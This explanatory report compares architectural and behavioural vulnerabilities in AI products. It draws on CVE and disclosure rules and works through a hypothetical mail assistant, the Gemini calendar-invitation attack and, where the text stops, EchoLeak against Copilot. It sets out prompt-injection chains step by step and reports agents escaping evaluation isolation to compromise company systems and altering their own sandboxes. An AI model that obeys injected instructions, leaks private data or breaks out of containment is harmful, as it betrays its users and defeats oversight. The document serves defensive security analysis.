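# Behavioural and architectural vulnerabilities in AI systems, and how security testing treats each

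## What does a security tester normally have to prove?

A product built on an AI model can be insecure in two broad ways. An architectural vulnerability is a mistake in the ordinary software around the model, such as a missing permission check, which an engineer can point to and change. A behavioural vulnerability is a tendency of the trained model to do, when given the right text, something its developers meant to prevent. The difference matters to testers because a mistake in code usually causes a failure every time someone triggers it, whereas a model can fail on one attempt and not on the next. Testers developed their rules of evidence on ordinary software, long before they had chatbots to test.

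### Vulnerabilities, exploits and penetration tests

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in software, hardware or configuration that someone can exploit. The definition is in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide CISA wrote with the NSA and with Japanese, Dutch and British agencies. *Vulnerability*, part of the disclosure guide from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines the term more widely as any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. Because it includes behaviours, this definition could cover a model that people can persuade to do things it shouldn't, though the centre was mainly thinking of ordinary software.

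An exploit is the means of using the weakness. The software trade association BSA defines it as a program or sample code that causes unintended behaviour when run against a vulnerable system. A proof of concept is the minimal version, a repeatable demonstration that an attacker could exploit the flaw. Under CERT/CC's *Request Guidelines*, it can be code or written instructions, submitted with the exact version affected and an account of how the reporter found the problem. It should not do damage. CISA wants researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to confirm it, so a proof of concept against a customer database should fetch only one record, from a test account.

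Many such demonstrations come out of penetration tests, in which people attack an organisation's systems with its permission. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the procedure. The testers first agree rules and goals with management. They then map the target, note which programs and versions it runs, and compare these with databases of known flaws. At that point the flaws are only suspected, as are those found by an automated vulnerability scanner. In the attack phase the testers try to exploit each suspected flaw, and a success confirms it. The first success often gives less access than an attacker would want, so the testers use that access to map the target further and look for a second flaw to combine with the first. They keep logs throughout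 and write a report at the end.

Scarfone and colleagues say the purpose of this kind of work is "to prove that a vulnerability exists" and to show what an attacker gains from it. For most of the flaws on their list, one successful attack does both.

### A flaw that works every time

SQL injection is the textbook case. Programs use SQL to query databases. MITRE's *CWE-89*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a website that lets users search a table for items they own. The program builds each query by joining some fixed text, the user's name, and whatever the user typed in the search box. The database should return the rows where the user is the owner and the item's name matches the search.

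Now an attacker types a quotation mark into the box. The database treats it as the end of the item name and the rest of the attacker's text as part of the command. If that text adds "or" followed by a condition that is always true, both restrictions stop applying and the database returns every row in the table, including other users' rows. The same text sent to the same program produces the same result every time. MITRE records that in 2008 a single attack string compromised a large number of web servers running many different programs.

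The fix is just as definite. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. It only searches for an item whose name matches the attacker's string.

Some older flaws are harder to reproduce. Scarfone and colleagues also list race conditions, where an attack succeeds only if it lands during the interval when a program holds raised privileges. A tester may need many tries to hit that interval. But the interval exists because of how someone wrote the program, and a developer who knows about it can find the code responsible and fix it.

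### What a proof of concept does for each party

The recipient of a report uses the proof of concept to decide whether to believe it. CERT/CC's *Report Validation* treats a report as an assertion that someone has to check, preferably by having the vendor, or an analyst who is neither vendor nor reporter, confirm the flaw independently. If neither has done so, the analyst weighs signs of credibility. Enough detail to reproduce the flaw and proof-of-concept code or steps both count in the report's favour, while a bare link to a video counts against it. The analyst is supposed to start by presuming that the report is credible, because wasting some work on a bad report is thought to do less harm than turning away a good one.

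CISA lists a *minimised* proof of concept among the marks of an ideal report because the vendor's developers need to find the fault. Once every step that makes no difference is removed, what remains points to the cause. In the SQL case, that is one search box and one quotation mark, so a developer can go straight to the line that builds the query. CISA also urges developers to look for other examples of the same class of flaw. This is practical when the fault has a recognisable pattern in code, because they can search for every other place where the program puts user text directly into a command.

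Once a patch exists, CISA recommends that the vendor share it with the researcher for validation. The natural way to validate it is to rerun the proof of concept, which should no longer return other people's rows. Passing this test shows only that one route is closed. A patch that merely blocks the offending character will pass, but it may leave the flaw open to an attacker who finds another way to write the same thing. MITRE calls that kind of blocking "riddled with loopholes". A parameterised query justifies more confidence, but that confidence comes from reading the code as well as from the rerun.

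### Four assumptions behind the method

In March 2026 the security firm NVISO wrote down what testers had long taken for granted. According to NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, traditional testing assumes that:

- for a given input, someone can define the right output;
- the system behaves deterministically, so that the same input gives the same output;
- the logic sits mainly in source code;
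- the security boundaries are explicit.

A security boundary here is a line between users, data or privileges that a system is meant to enforce. The SQL example fits every item on the list. The right output is the user's own rows, the tester can reproduce the wrong output on demand, the mistake is in a line of code, and everybody agrees that one customer should not see another's items.

NVISO argues that AI systems break most of these assumptions because of how developers build them, even when no one has made an error. It compares a function that calculates a discount with a model that summarises meeting notes. A tester can check that the function returns 10 for an input of 100, but a summary may be fine as either three bullet points or two paragraphs. The model's output depends on its training data and the text it receives, so a tester cannot determine it by reading the source code. Hostile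 input can also come from sources that a tester of web forms would not have listed, such as a retrieved document, a log file or an image.

NVISO describes a team that shipped a chatbot with a rule never to reveal its internal instructions. The team had tested it against known attacks, but two days after launch a user extracted the instructions with a variation missing from the test suite. NVISO names neither the team nor the product, so the story is more an illustration than evidence. The case is awkward because nothing crashed or, by the standards of ordinary software, malfunctioned.

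A tester can very often write down what must not happen, such as the internal instructions appearing in the reply, even though nobody can write down the one correct summary of a meeting. The claim about undefinable outputs is therefore too broad. NVISO takes a similar position when it recommends testing whether behaviour stays within bounds. It also points out that much of an AI product is still ordinary software. Authentication, input validation, output filtering and rate limits remain deterministic, and the old methods still work on them.

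### Language models, agents and injected instructions

A language model is a program that continues text by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. That text is the model's context. Developers who build a product on a model usually start the context with a system prompt, which contains plain-language instructions for the model, such as to act as a concise financial assistant. The user's messages come after it.

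A model by itself can only produce text. To let it act, developers surround it with a harness, the software that feeds it text, runs its tools and enforces permissions. A tool is a function that the model can request, such as a web search. When the model produces text requesting a search, the harness recognises the request, runs the search and adds the result to the context, where it shapes what the model produces next. An agent is a model that uses tools over several such steps. NIST (2025) notes that hostile text entering the context along the way can hijack the agent and make it carry out an attacker's actions.

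Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because everything in the context reaches the model through one channel. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. The developer's instruction and the candidate's CV sit in the same context, so if the candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the system to approve it, the model may do so. This is indirect prompt injection, because the text arrives in content that the model processes for someone other than the attacker, in this case the recruiter.

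NIST compares the underlying flaw to SQL injection, since in both cases attackers hide instructions in data. David C, a technical director at the centre, thinks the comparison is dangerous. The two accounts agree about the cause, but the comparison could lead developers to expect a similar fix. Databases distinguish commands from data, and parameterised queries enforce that distinction. Because a model only predicts the next token, there may never be an equivalent fix.

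A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. The developer Simon Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, objected in January 2024 to an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy for doing the same. Keeping the terms separate is useful because the victims differ. The user who types a jailbreak is the attacker, while the user of a system under indirect injection may only have asked for a summary.

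Valid reports of prompt injection rose by 540 per cent in 2025, according to figures NVISO cites from HackerOne, a company through which firms pay outsiders to find flaws. The rise may have started from a small base, but it means many more people now have to decide what counts as a valid report.

### A mail assistant with two flaws

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant, built from the parts just described, that reads, searches and sends mail. An employee asks what the accountant wrote about an invoice. The model requests a search, the harness runs it on the employee's mailbox and adds the messages it finds to the context, and the model writes an answer. If a message has an attachment, the answer includes a web address where the employee can download it.

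Flaw A is in that address, and the model plays no part in the flaw, the test or the fix. The server behind the address sends the file without checking who requested it. A tester sets up two accounts, signs in to one, and requests an attachment that belongs to the other. The server sends the file every time. The vendor repeats the steps, and a developer finds the code that serves attachments and adds the missing check. The server then refuses the tester's request.

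Flaw B begins with a message from outside that instructs the assistant to forward private mail to a stranger. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's messages, the harness puts the hostile one into the context with the rest. Sometimes the model then outputs a call to the send tool, the harness runs it, and the private mail leaves the company. At other times the employee only gets a summary.

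The tester can easily say what went wrong in flaw B, because private mail in a stranger's inbox is a clear violation. Proving it to someone else is harder. If an engineer at the vendor opens the same message once and gets an ordinary summary, that neither confirms nor refutes the report. CERT/CC advises recipients who cannot reproduce a flaw to go back to the reporter and say specifically what they tried. That helps if the engineer and the tester did different things, but with flaw B they may have done exactly the same thing and got different results.

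## What makes a flaw architectural, and what makes it behavioural?

The mail assistant's flaw A, a missing check, and flaw B, a tendency to obey hostile mail, differ in cause, location, trigger and remedy.

An architectural vulnerability is a flaw in the code, configuration, permissions or data flow around a model, caused by a choice or oversight by whoever built or configured the product. The tester can usually state exactly what triggers it, such as a request from the wrong account, and the failure occurs whenever that condition holds. A second engineer can check the fix by reading it.

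A behavioural vulnerability is a trained model's tendency to produce output or actions that break its intended policy, given inputs that can occur or that somebody can supply. It comes from training, which adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output. Engineers cannot normally trace the tendency to a few of those numbers as they would trace a fault to a line of code. The trigger makes the failure more likely but does not guarantee it, and remedies make it less likely. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that when developers train a model never to do something, the guarantee holds only with some probability, which depends on the inputs and the surrounding context.

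| Flaw | Kind | Cause and location | Trigger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing authorisation | Architectural | A developer left a check out of the server's code | Any request for another user's file | Add the check |
| Unsafe deserialisation | Architectural | The loading software runs code hidden in a model file | Opening a tampered file | Use a file format that cannot carry code |
| Over-broad tool permission | Architectural | The configuration gives a tool more power than the task needs | Any tool request that uses the extra power | Narrow the permission |
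| Jailbreak | Behavioural | Training left gaps in what the model refuses | A user's prompt, on some attempts | More training, filters |
| Following injected text | Behavioural | The trained model responds to instructions wherever they appear in its context | Hostile text in a document, on some runs | More training, marking of outside text |
| Acting beyond the task | Behavioural | The trained model takes steps that nobody requested | Ordinary work, with no attacker | More training, clearer instructions |

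Deserialisation turns a stored file back into objects in a computer's memory. Some formats for storing models, such as Python's pickle, let the file carry code that runs during loading, so an attacker who tampers with the file can take over the machine before the model produces any output. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* assigns this flaw to the loading framework, since converting the file to a safe format removes the risk.

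The last row of the table covers failures that need no attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) cites a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations, running with reduced model safeguards, got around their isolation through shared infrastructure, and they compromised systems at both companies. The incident belongs only partly in that row because the shared infrastructure was part of the architecture.

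### Three meanings of "architectural"

Here, "architectural" refers to the software around the model. *Parallax* (2026), a proposal for keeping agents separate from the systems they act on, uses the same pair of terms. It uses "architectural isolation rather than behavioral guarantees" to protect the one component on which its whole security depends.

Other people use "architectural" to describe the design of the model itself. At Infosecurity Europe in June 2026, Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works at Pillar Security, called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fogel, like David C, attributes the problem to all text reaching the model through a single channel. Fogel is explaining why models have the tendency, which is compatible with calling the tendency behavioural. The company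 that bought the mail assistant cannot change how language models take in text, and the model's developer cannot fix the problem by correcting a line of code either.

The third meaning is older than language models. In *Getting Past the Bug Parade*, Gary McGraw divides software defects into bugs in the code and flaws in the design. His example of a bug is a call to gets(), a C function that accepts input of any length and so almost guarantees that an attacker can overflow the memory set aside for it. A scanning tool can find every such call. A system that lets an attacker intercept traffic between two parties has a design flaw, which reviewers seldom find by reading code because each line may be correct. McGraw estimates, from his own experience and Microsoft's, that each kind accounts for about half of security defects.

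In a mailing-list message quoted in *Bugs and flaws* (Peterson, 2006), McGraw said he had introduced the terms "bug" and "flaw" after a workshop in 2003 because he thought the field was neglecting architecture. He conceded that the range between the two was "rather slippery". Peterson suggested that, in practice, developers can fix a bug where it occurs, while a flaw may need a countermeasure at another level of the system.

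Both of McGraw's categories are architectural in the sense used here, because people wrote the code and chose the design. He lists SQL injection as a bug, and a slide deck from Cigital (2012), where he was chief technology officer, lists broken access control among the "architectural flaws". Flaw A could be either. If a developer forgot one check, it is a bug. If the designers assumed that nobody would guess an attachment's address, it is a design flaw, and the same mistake probably affects other parts of the product.

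His distinction is relevant to prompt injection. In 2014 the IEEE Computer Society founded a Center for Secure Design to draw attention to design flaws, as ADTmag's *Bugs Are Bad, But So Are Flaws* (2014) reported. BetaNews' *The top 10 security software design flaws and how to avoid them* reported that the center advised designers to "strictly separate data and control instructions" and never to process control instructions from untrusted sources. A product that places a stranger's email in the same context as the developer's instructions goes against this advice by design. So three people could agree on every fact about prompt injection and still classify it differently, one as a design flaw, another as a problem of model architecture and the third as a behavioural vulnerability.

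### What counts as a vulnerability, and what counts as a flaw

The CVE Program maintains the public list of known vulnerabilities and gives each one an identifier, so that vendors and customers know they are discussing the same one. The organisations that assign the identifiers, many of them vendors, follow common rules.

The current edition of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) defines a vulnerability in two parts. The first is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate a security policy, whether or not anyone has written the policy down. The second part closely resembles CERT/CC's definition.

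An older CVE definition, which NIST quotes on its National Vulnerability Database website, was narrower. It described a vulnerability as a weakness in "computational logic (e.g., code)" that is usually mitigated by changing the code. Flaw A fits that wording perfectly, but flaw B fits it badly because nobody can find the code responsible for the model's choice. The 2024 edition of the CVE Program's rules already contained the broader wording.

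The current rules also forbid assigners to decide a case solely because the product uses AI, and prompt injections have received identifiers. One example is CVE-2024-3303, which affects GitLab, a platform where teams store code and track issues. According to the record reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The record classifies the flaw as a weakness in how the product constructs its prompts. The catalogue therefore lists the consequences of a model's behaviour as a vulnerability, but attributes the weakness to something the developers built.

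Under the rules, behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability, which excludes a chatbot's rudeness or biased job references. Microsoft's bounty programme has similarly excluded prompt injections unless they reach other users' privileged information. The rules also generally exclude ways round an inherently imperfect detection technique, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a vulnerability of its own. This exclusion could matter a great deal for AI products, because many of their safeguards are classifiers that catch most bad inputs but miss some, and a jailbreak that gets past one may not qualify as a vulnerability. The rules leave room for judgement, though, and assigners who still cannot decide after a good-faith effort should issue an identifier.

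*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a wider term, "flaw", to cover what the CVE definition misses. It defines a flaw as "any unexpected model behavior that is outside of the defined intent and ..." of the model's design. Intent means the model's stated purpose and intended uses, and scope means the boundaries of its intended operation, including known limitations. The vendor sets out both in a model card, which publicly describes the model, or in a system card, which covers the whole product. A flaw can exist without an attacker. For example, an image generator has a flaw if its vendor promises that it is free of demographic bias but its images show such bias.

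This definition has exclusions too. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some messages, so a vendor learns little from a report of one missed message. Cattell and colleagues would be more interested in a report of an easy way round the filter. They also let vendors declare limits. If a vendor releases a bare model and states that it has no protections, prompt injection is out of scope. The same behaviour can therefore be a flaw in one product and an accepted limitation in another.

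A vendor could reduce its number of flaws by promising less. Cattell and colleagues propose two protections against this. An independent panel would hear appeals when a vendor rejects a report, and a "common use" clause would bring widespread uses into scope even if the vendor had never listed them. Whether these protections would work is an open question, and a later note from AI Village, the hacker community to which Cattell belongs, calls the process mostly untested.

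Flaw A is a vulnerability under the CVE rules but not unexpected *model* behaviour. An earlier version of the paper, *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024), directs such reports to the CVE authority responsible for the affected component. Biased job references are a flaw if the card promises fairness, but they are not a CVE vulnerability. Flaw B meets both definitions, since it breaks a security policy and no vendor intends its assistant to forward private mail to strangers. The vendor can't determine from either definition whether to work on the model or on the harness.

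### Replacing the model with a script

One way to find out what harm a product's architecture permits is to imagine replacing the model with a script that emits the worst possible output, while leaving the product's tools, permissions, data and accounts unchanged. The script receives everything the model would receive and can request any tool the model could request, with any arguments. Its author knows how the product works. If the script can cause harm to data or systems, the architecture permits that harm.

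The tester then replaces the model with a second script that always outputs what the developers would have wanted. If the harm still occurs, the model does not contribute to it.

Flaw A appears with both scripts because the server sends the attachment to anyone who requests the address, regardless of what the assistant has written. A is therefore purely architectural.

With flaw B, the result depends on the script. The worst script requests a search for private messages and then the send tool with a stranger's address, and the harness carries out both requests every time. With the well-behaved script, no mail leaks. Flaw B therefore has an architectural part, a harness that will send private mail to anyone, and a behavioural part, a model that sometimes requests it. A tester can reliably demonstrate the architectural part by giving the harness a forged tool request and checking the stranger's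 inbox. To measure how often the model would make that request, the tester has to run the real model repeatedly.

Recent work on agent security often starts from the same assumption as the first script. David C equates the impact of a prompt injection with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. Brauchler's *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (2024) lists attacks on AI applications by treating the model itself as a threat actor. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares the model to a computer user who may fall for a phishing email. An operating system should stay secure whatever its users do, and likewise an agent's protections should hold even when an attacker controls the model's output.

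*AgentCrypt* (2025) states the assumption mathematically. A language model normally chooses each token partly at random from candidates of varying likelihood. *AgentCrypt* treats the agent as a semi-malicious adversary, a term from cryptography for a party that follows the prescribed procedure but picks its own random values. The adversary can thus steer the model to any output it is capable of producing, however improbable. If the surrounding software is secure against this adversary, it stays secure whichever of those outputs the model produces. The paper argues that this strictness is needed because even a perfect score on a benchmark of known attacks does not guarantee security against a query an attacker has crafted for a particular system.

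The worst-case script can also expose weaknesses in containment, the limits in code on what a model's output can cause. Fogel described attacks made easier by an allow-list, a list of commands approved in advance, because it already included every command the attacker needed. In other cases, the agent's output changed the boundaries of its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to confine it. A tester who only watched a well-behaved model might never notice either problem.

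The test has a weakness, because almost every useful agent fails it. A mail assistant has to be able to send mail, so the worst script can always send something harmful to somebody. A harm that the architecture permits is therefore a vulnerability only if it also goes beyond what some policy allows. For the mail assistant, the policy is easy to state: private mail should not go to a stranger without the employee's consent. For agents with broader jobs, it can be much harder. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* points out that there may be no policy beyond the user's request in ordinary language, and no fixed program from which anyone could infer one.

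### Harmful text, poisoned data and rules in the prompt

Some jailbreaks only produce text. Suppose a chatbot with no tools gives a user instructions for making a weapon. The worst script would print the same instructions, without harming any data or computer system. Any harm would come later, through the person who read them. Under the script test, this flaw is purely behavioural.

That changes if other software processes the text. If a web page runs the chatbot's reply as code instead of displaying it, a malicious script in the reply can attack the reader's browser, and the page has an ordinary architectural vulnerability. It may also change if the vendor has promised a filter. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a language model whose model card lists hate speech as a possible output, inside a product whose system card describes a second model that blocks it. If the harness fails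 to pass long replies to the second model, an engineer can find the omission and fix it. If the second model receives a hateful reply but rates it harmless, the product has a behavioural flaw in its filter as well as in its chatbot.

Poisoned training data is harder to classify. An attacker adds malicious samples to a model's training data, and the model learns to respond to a hidden trigger, for instance by mislabelling any image that contains a certain mark. This tendency is behavioural because it is in the weights. But it got there through a data flow that engineers control, and they could have checked where the samples came from. It can also be easier to reproduce than most behavioural flaws and confined to one model file, which users can replace.

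For these reasons NVIDIA, which otherwise opposes CVE identifiers for models, accepts that a deliberately poisoned model may deserve one. The CVE rules allow, but don't require, assigners to treat a product modified to be malicious as a vulnerability. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sorts entries from 2021 to 2025 into three groups, one of them for the AI supply chain, and NVIDIA too would treat most poisoning as a supply-chain problem. The script test doesn't help here, because the worst script behaves just as badly whether the original model was poisoned or clean. It makes sense to record the missing check on the training data and the backdoor in the weights as two findings, because adding the check protects the next model but customers may still be running the old one.

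A system prompt used for access control can be mistaken for part of the architecture. For example, a shop's support chatbot might have access to the entire order database, with a system prompt telling the model to discuss only the current customer's orders. An engineer can find and edit that instruction, and it usually works. But it is only more text in the model's context, and the worst possible script running in the model's place would ignore it and print every customer's orders.

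The architectural vulnerability in the shop's product is the unrestricted query tool. Rewording the sentence is a behavioural remedy, because it may change how often the model discloses other people's orders. If the developers make the tool return only the signed-in customer's rows, no output from the model can disclose anyone else's, however the sentence is worded. NVISO's chatbot, which had a rule never to reveal its internal instructions, is harder to repair this way because the secret was in the prompt. The surest fix is to keep anything out of the prompt that would do damage if a user read it.

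### Is every behavioural flaw somebody's design flaw?

A more sweeping objection is that the behavioural category is a mistake. Models are known to be unreliable, so whoever connects one to a mailbox and trusts its output has made a design error, and that error is the vulnerability. NVIDIA comes close to this position. It compares the model to a database under SQL injection, where the database works as designed but the application in front of it fails to control the queries. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model is likewise applying its parameters as trained, and that the failure lies in the application that did not detect or limit hostile input. It adds that most of these attacks work on models in general, so an identifier for one model would not help anyone fix the problem.

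Others hold a milder version of the same view. The minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record that the programme's AI working group found that most issues lie in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends that designers treat the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats a running program, and enforce security outside it. It argues that this would prevent a large share of attacks by design, though it acknowledges open research problems in applying older security mechanisms to agents.

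The objection is largely right about flaw B. The company can change its harness today, but nobody can promise that the model will never follow a hostile message. The same goes for the shop's order database.

NVIDIA's argument that the model works as trained is weaker. The second part of the CVE definition covers behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, and makes no exception for components that work as designed. The database comparison also leaves out that a developer who allows SQL injection could have used a safe method, the parameterised query, which has no equivalent for language models.

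The CVE rules were not written with language models in mind, but they contain a distinction that fits this dispute. When products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality, each gets its own identifier if a secure way to use that functionality exists. If none exists, one identifier covers them all. For language models, this suggests that the answer depends on the job. Where developers can limit the effects of the model's output, as the shop can, a secure way exists and the fault lies with the product that didn't use it. Where the job requires the model to read strangers' text and act freely on it, there may be no secure way to build the product, and David C advises that such a job may not be a good use for a language model.

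Even under strict containment, the model's behaviour can still cause harm. Suppose the company removes the send tool from its mail assistant. A hostile message can still lead the model to write a false summary, perhaps one that gives the wrong bank details for the accountant's invoice. The harness has run no forbidden action, and its permissions are as narrow as they can be for an assistant that reads mail. The employee relied on the summary, but the product is meant to provide summaries that people can rely on.

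## Which part is at fault when an attack passes through both?

In flaw B, private mail leaves the company only if the model follows the instructions in the stranger's message and the harness then sends the mail. Many disclosed attacks on AI products depend on both parts in this way, and someone has to decide which part to repair.

### How often a model takes part

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, looked for such attacks in public vulnerability databases. They collected the vulnerabilities that three databases recorded for 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software. Merging duplicates left 2,888. The researchers then read the descriptions, proofs of concept and patches, and found 205 vulnerabilities (7 per cent) in which a language model plays a part.

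To qualify, the model must have at least one of three roles:

- As the *source*, it is where the attack enters, for instance through a user's prompt, and its processing of that input triggers a flaw in a connected component.
- As the *actuator*, it is a link in the middle, which turns the attacker's text into something that reaches the vulnerable code.
- As the *target*, it is what the attack finally subverts, for instance by defeating its safety training.

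One of their examples is CVE-2024-8309, a vulnerability in the LangChain framework. It affects a component that lets people question a database in plain English. The model translates each question into a database query, and the component runs it. An attacker can word a question so that the model writes a malicious query, which can give the attacker control of the whole database. The model is an actuator here, and arguably also a source.

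Ma and colleagues found that models were most often targets and least often sources. They conclude that models are seldom the root cause of these vulnerabilities, but the roles can't support that conclusion. The paper defines a source as an entry point, which need not be the cause. SQL injection can enter through a search box, for example, without the box being at fault. An actuator that obeys hostile text, however, may contribute a great deal to the harm. The three roles describe an attack's route, and two people could agree on the route while disagreeing about what to fix.

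The 7 per cent figure shows that most known flaws in AI frameworks are ordinary ones, which a tester can find without knowing much about language models. Ma and colleagues take the other 93 per cent as evidence that the databases misclassify vulnerabilities. But the databases list flaws by the component affected, so a file-handling bug in a model server belongs under that server whether or not the model is involved.

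This sample provides little evidence of how common behavioural flaws are, because it includes a vulnerability only if somebody could name an affected open-source component. If a hosted chatbot follows hostile text and its developer responds with more training, there may be no component to name, no version number and no database entry. A search like this one will therefore undercount purely behavioural flaws, and nobody can tell from the databases by how much.

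Even the 205 cases look much like ordinary software flaws. Code injection is the most common category, with 31 cases, followed by unsafe deserialisation (19) and path traversal (17), in which an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder.

### Repairing the mixed cases

Ma and colleagues also wanted to know whether coding agents could repair such vulnerabilities. They needed cases they could run, so they dropped 104 of the 205. Some reports did not identify a version of the code, and some descriptions lacked detail. They could not reproduce other cases consistently because the reports left out steps or details of the environment. The loss of half the sample therefore mostly reflects poor reporting and does not measure how erratic models are.

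For each of the remaining 101 cases, they built a container, a self-contained copy of the vulnerable software and everything it needs, and wrote a script that reliably triggers the flaw. Requiring a reliable trigger probably tilts the set towards flaws that depend mainly on the code rather than on the model's behaviour, because a flaw that appears in only one run in ten is hard to test with a script.

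They gave each case to five coding agents, running each agent on two models, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2-Codex. Two of the agents handle only Python, so those two attempted 71 cases. A patch can stop the script without being correct, so five researchers independently read every patch and settled their disagreements by discussion.

The best combination, an agent called OpenHands running on GPT-5.2-Codex, correctly repaired 54 of the 101 cases (53.47 per cent) at the first attempt. OpenHands and another agent, SWE-agent, had the best result on the 28 cases involving prompt injection, each repairing 8 (28.57 per cent). With GPT-4o, two of the agents repaired none of the 22 prompt injection cases they attempted.

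Ma and colleagues compare these results with a success rate of 71.8 per cent on "traditional software vulnerabilities", but that figure is OpenHands' score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of ordinary bug reports and feature requests in Python projects. Because the tasks and grading differ, the drop from 71.8 to 53.47 per cent may have little to do with language models.

Their own results allow a fairer comparison. OpenHands repaired 46 of the 73 cases that did not involve prompt injection, or 63 per cent, and 29 per cent of the 28 that did. The gap is wide, but with so few prompt injection cases, each one moves the lower figure by more than three points.

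Two of the failed patches show why these repairs are hard. The first was for a LlamaIndex component that lets people ask questions about financial data. The model writes an SQL query and a tool runs it, so an attacker can prompt the model to write a harmful one (CVE-2024-12909). The coding agent's patch passed the query through a library function that labels it as SQL text, but the database still ran whatever the model had written. A parameterised query would not have been enough either, because the attacker can influence the command itself.

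The second was for Vanna, a library that draws charts by running Python code the model writes (CVE-2024-5565). The coding agent's patch rejected more than twenty kinds of Python syntax and removed the language's built-in functions. This stopped the attack, but it also stopped Vanna from drawing normal charts. Across the experiment, of the patches that the agents managed to apply but that failed, over 70 per cent left an attack route open or damaged the product.

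Both flaws have a clear architectural part. If the worst possible script replaced the model, LlamaIndex would still run its queries and Vanna would still run its code. Finding the responsible line did not make either flaw easy to fix, because running what the model writes is each product's main purpose. A developer can limit the damage by putting the code Vanna runs in a sandbox without access to the network or private files, but someone still has to decide what a chart legitimately needs.

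### A calendar invitation, link by link

In January 2026 the security firm Miggo disclosed an attack on Gemini, Google's AI assistant, which can answer questions about a user's calendar. The Hacker News described the steps of the attack, based on Miggo's report.

The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions for Gemini in its description. Nothing happens until the victim asks Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether there are any meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then reads the calendar, including the invitation's description. It summarises the victim's private meetings, creates a new event with the summary in its description, and gives the victim a harmless answer. In many company calendars, the attacker could see the new event and read the summary.

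Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) quotes Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, as saying that Gemini "automatically ingests and interprets event data", so the harness was routinely putting strangers' text into the model's context. According to Dataconomy's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (2026), Google has a separate model that checks for malicious prompts, but it missed the attack's instructions because they looked innocuous.

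| Link | Kind | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's invitation puts text into the victim's calendar | Architectural | Holding back invitations from unknown senders |
| The harness gives Gemini the full description of every event | Architectural | Leaving out descriptions that outsiders wrote |
| The detection model passes the hostile text | Behavioural | A better detector, on most attempts |
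| Gemini follows the text and requests a new event | Behavioural | More training, on most attempts |
| The harness creates the event without asking the victim | Architectural | A confirmation step |
| The attacker can read the new event | Architectural | Making events private when the assistant creates them |

SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes the attack as bypassing Calendar's privacy controls. None of the accounts suggests that an access check failed as one does in flaw A. Gemini had permission to read the victim's meetings and create events, and it did both on the victim's authority. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks the authority to do something tricks the program into using its own.

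Eliyahu concluded that "vulnerabilities are no longer confined to code". That is fair but incomplete, since four of the six links are matters of data flow, permissions or configuration. These may not be mistakes, because each choice looks reasonable without the others. People want to receive invitations from strangers, they want an assistant that knows what a meeting is about, and colleagues often need to see each other's events.

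Breaking any one of the six links would have stopped this attack, so asking which one caused the leak doesn't settle which part is at fault. It is more useful to ask which link the vendor can remove for certain and which link other attacks share, and the two answers differ. Google can change who sees an event that Gemini creates, and that change will work every time, but the attacker's next message might tell Gemini to put the summary somewhere else. All such attacks rely on the model's tendency to follow instructions in retrieved text, which no one knows how to remove completely.

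If the detection model misses the hostile text half the time and Gemini follows half of what gets through, the attack works on a quarter of attempts. Halving Gemini's compliance through more training would reduce that to an eighth. If the new event is private, this version of the attack never works, whatever the other two rates are.

The Hacker News reports that the problem has since been addressed, but doesn't say which link changed. The fix could have been a new visibility setting or a retrained detector, and these would give a customer very different reasons for confidence.

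### A chain with more of its links in code

An earlier attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's mail and documents, is easier to analyse. *EchoLeak* (2025) is a case study of the attack (CVE-2025-32711), which began with an email from outside the company. The first failures were behavioural. Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts missed the hostile instructions in the email, and Copilot's model followed them, collecting private data and putting it into a web address in its answer.

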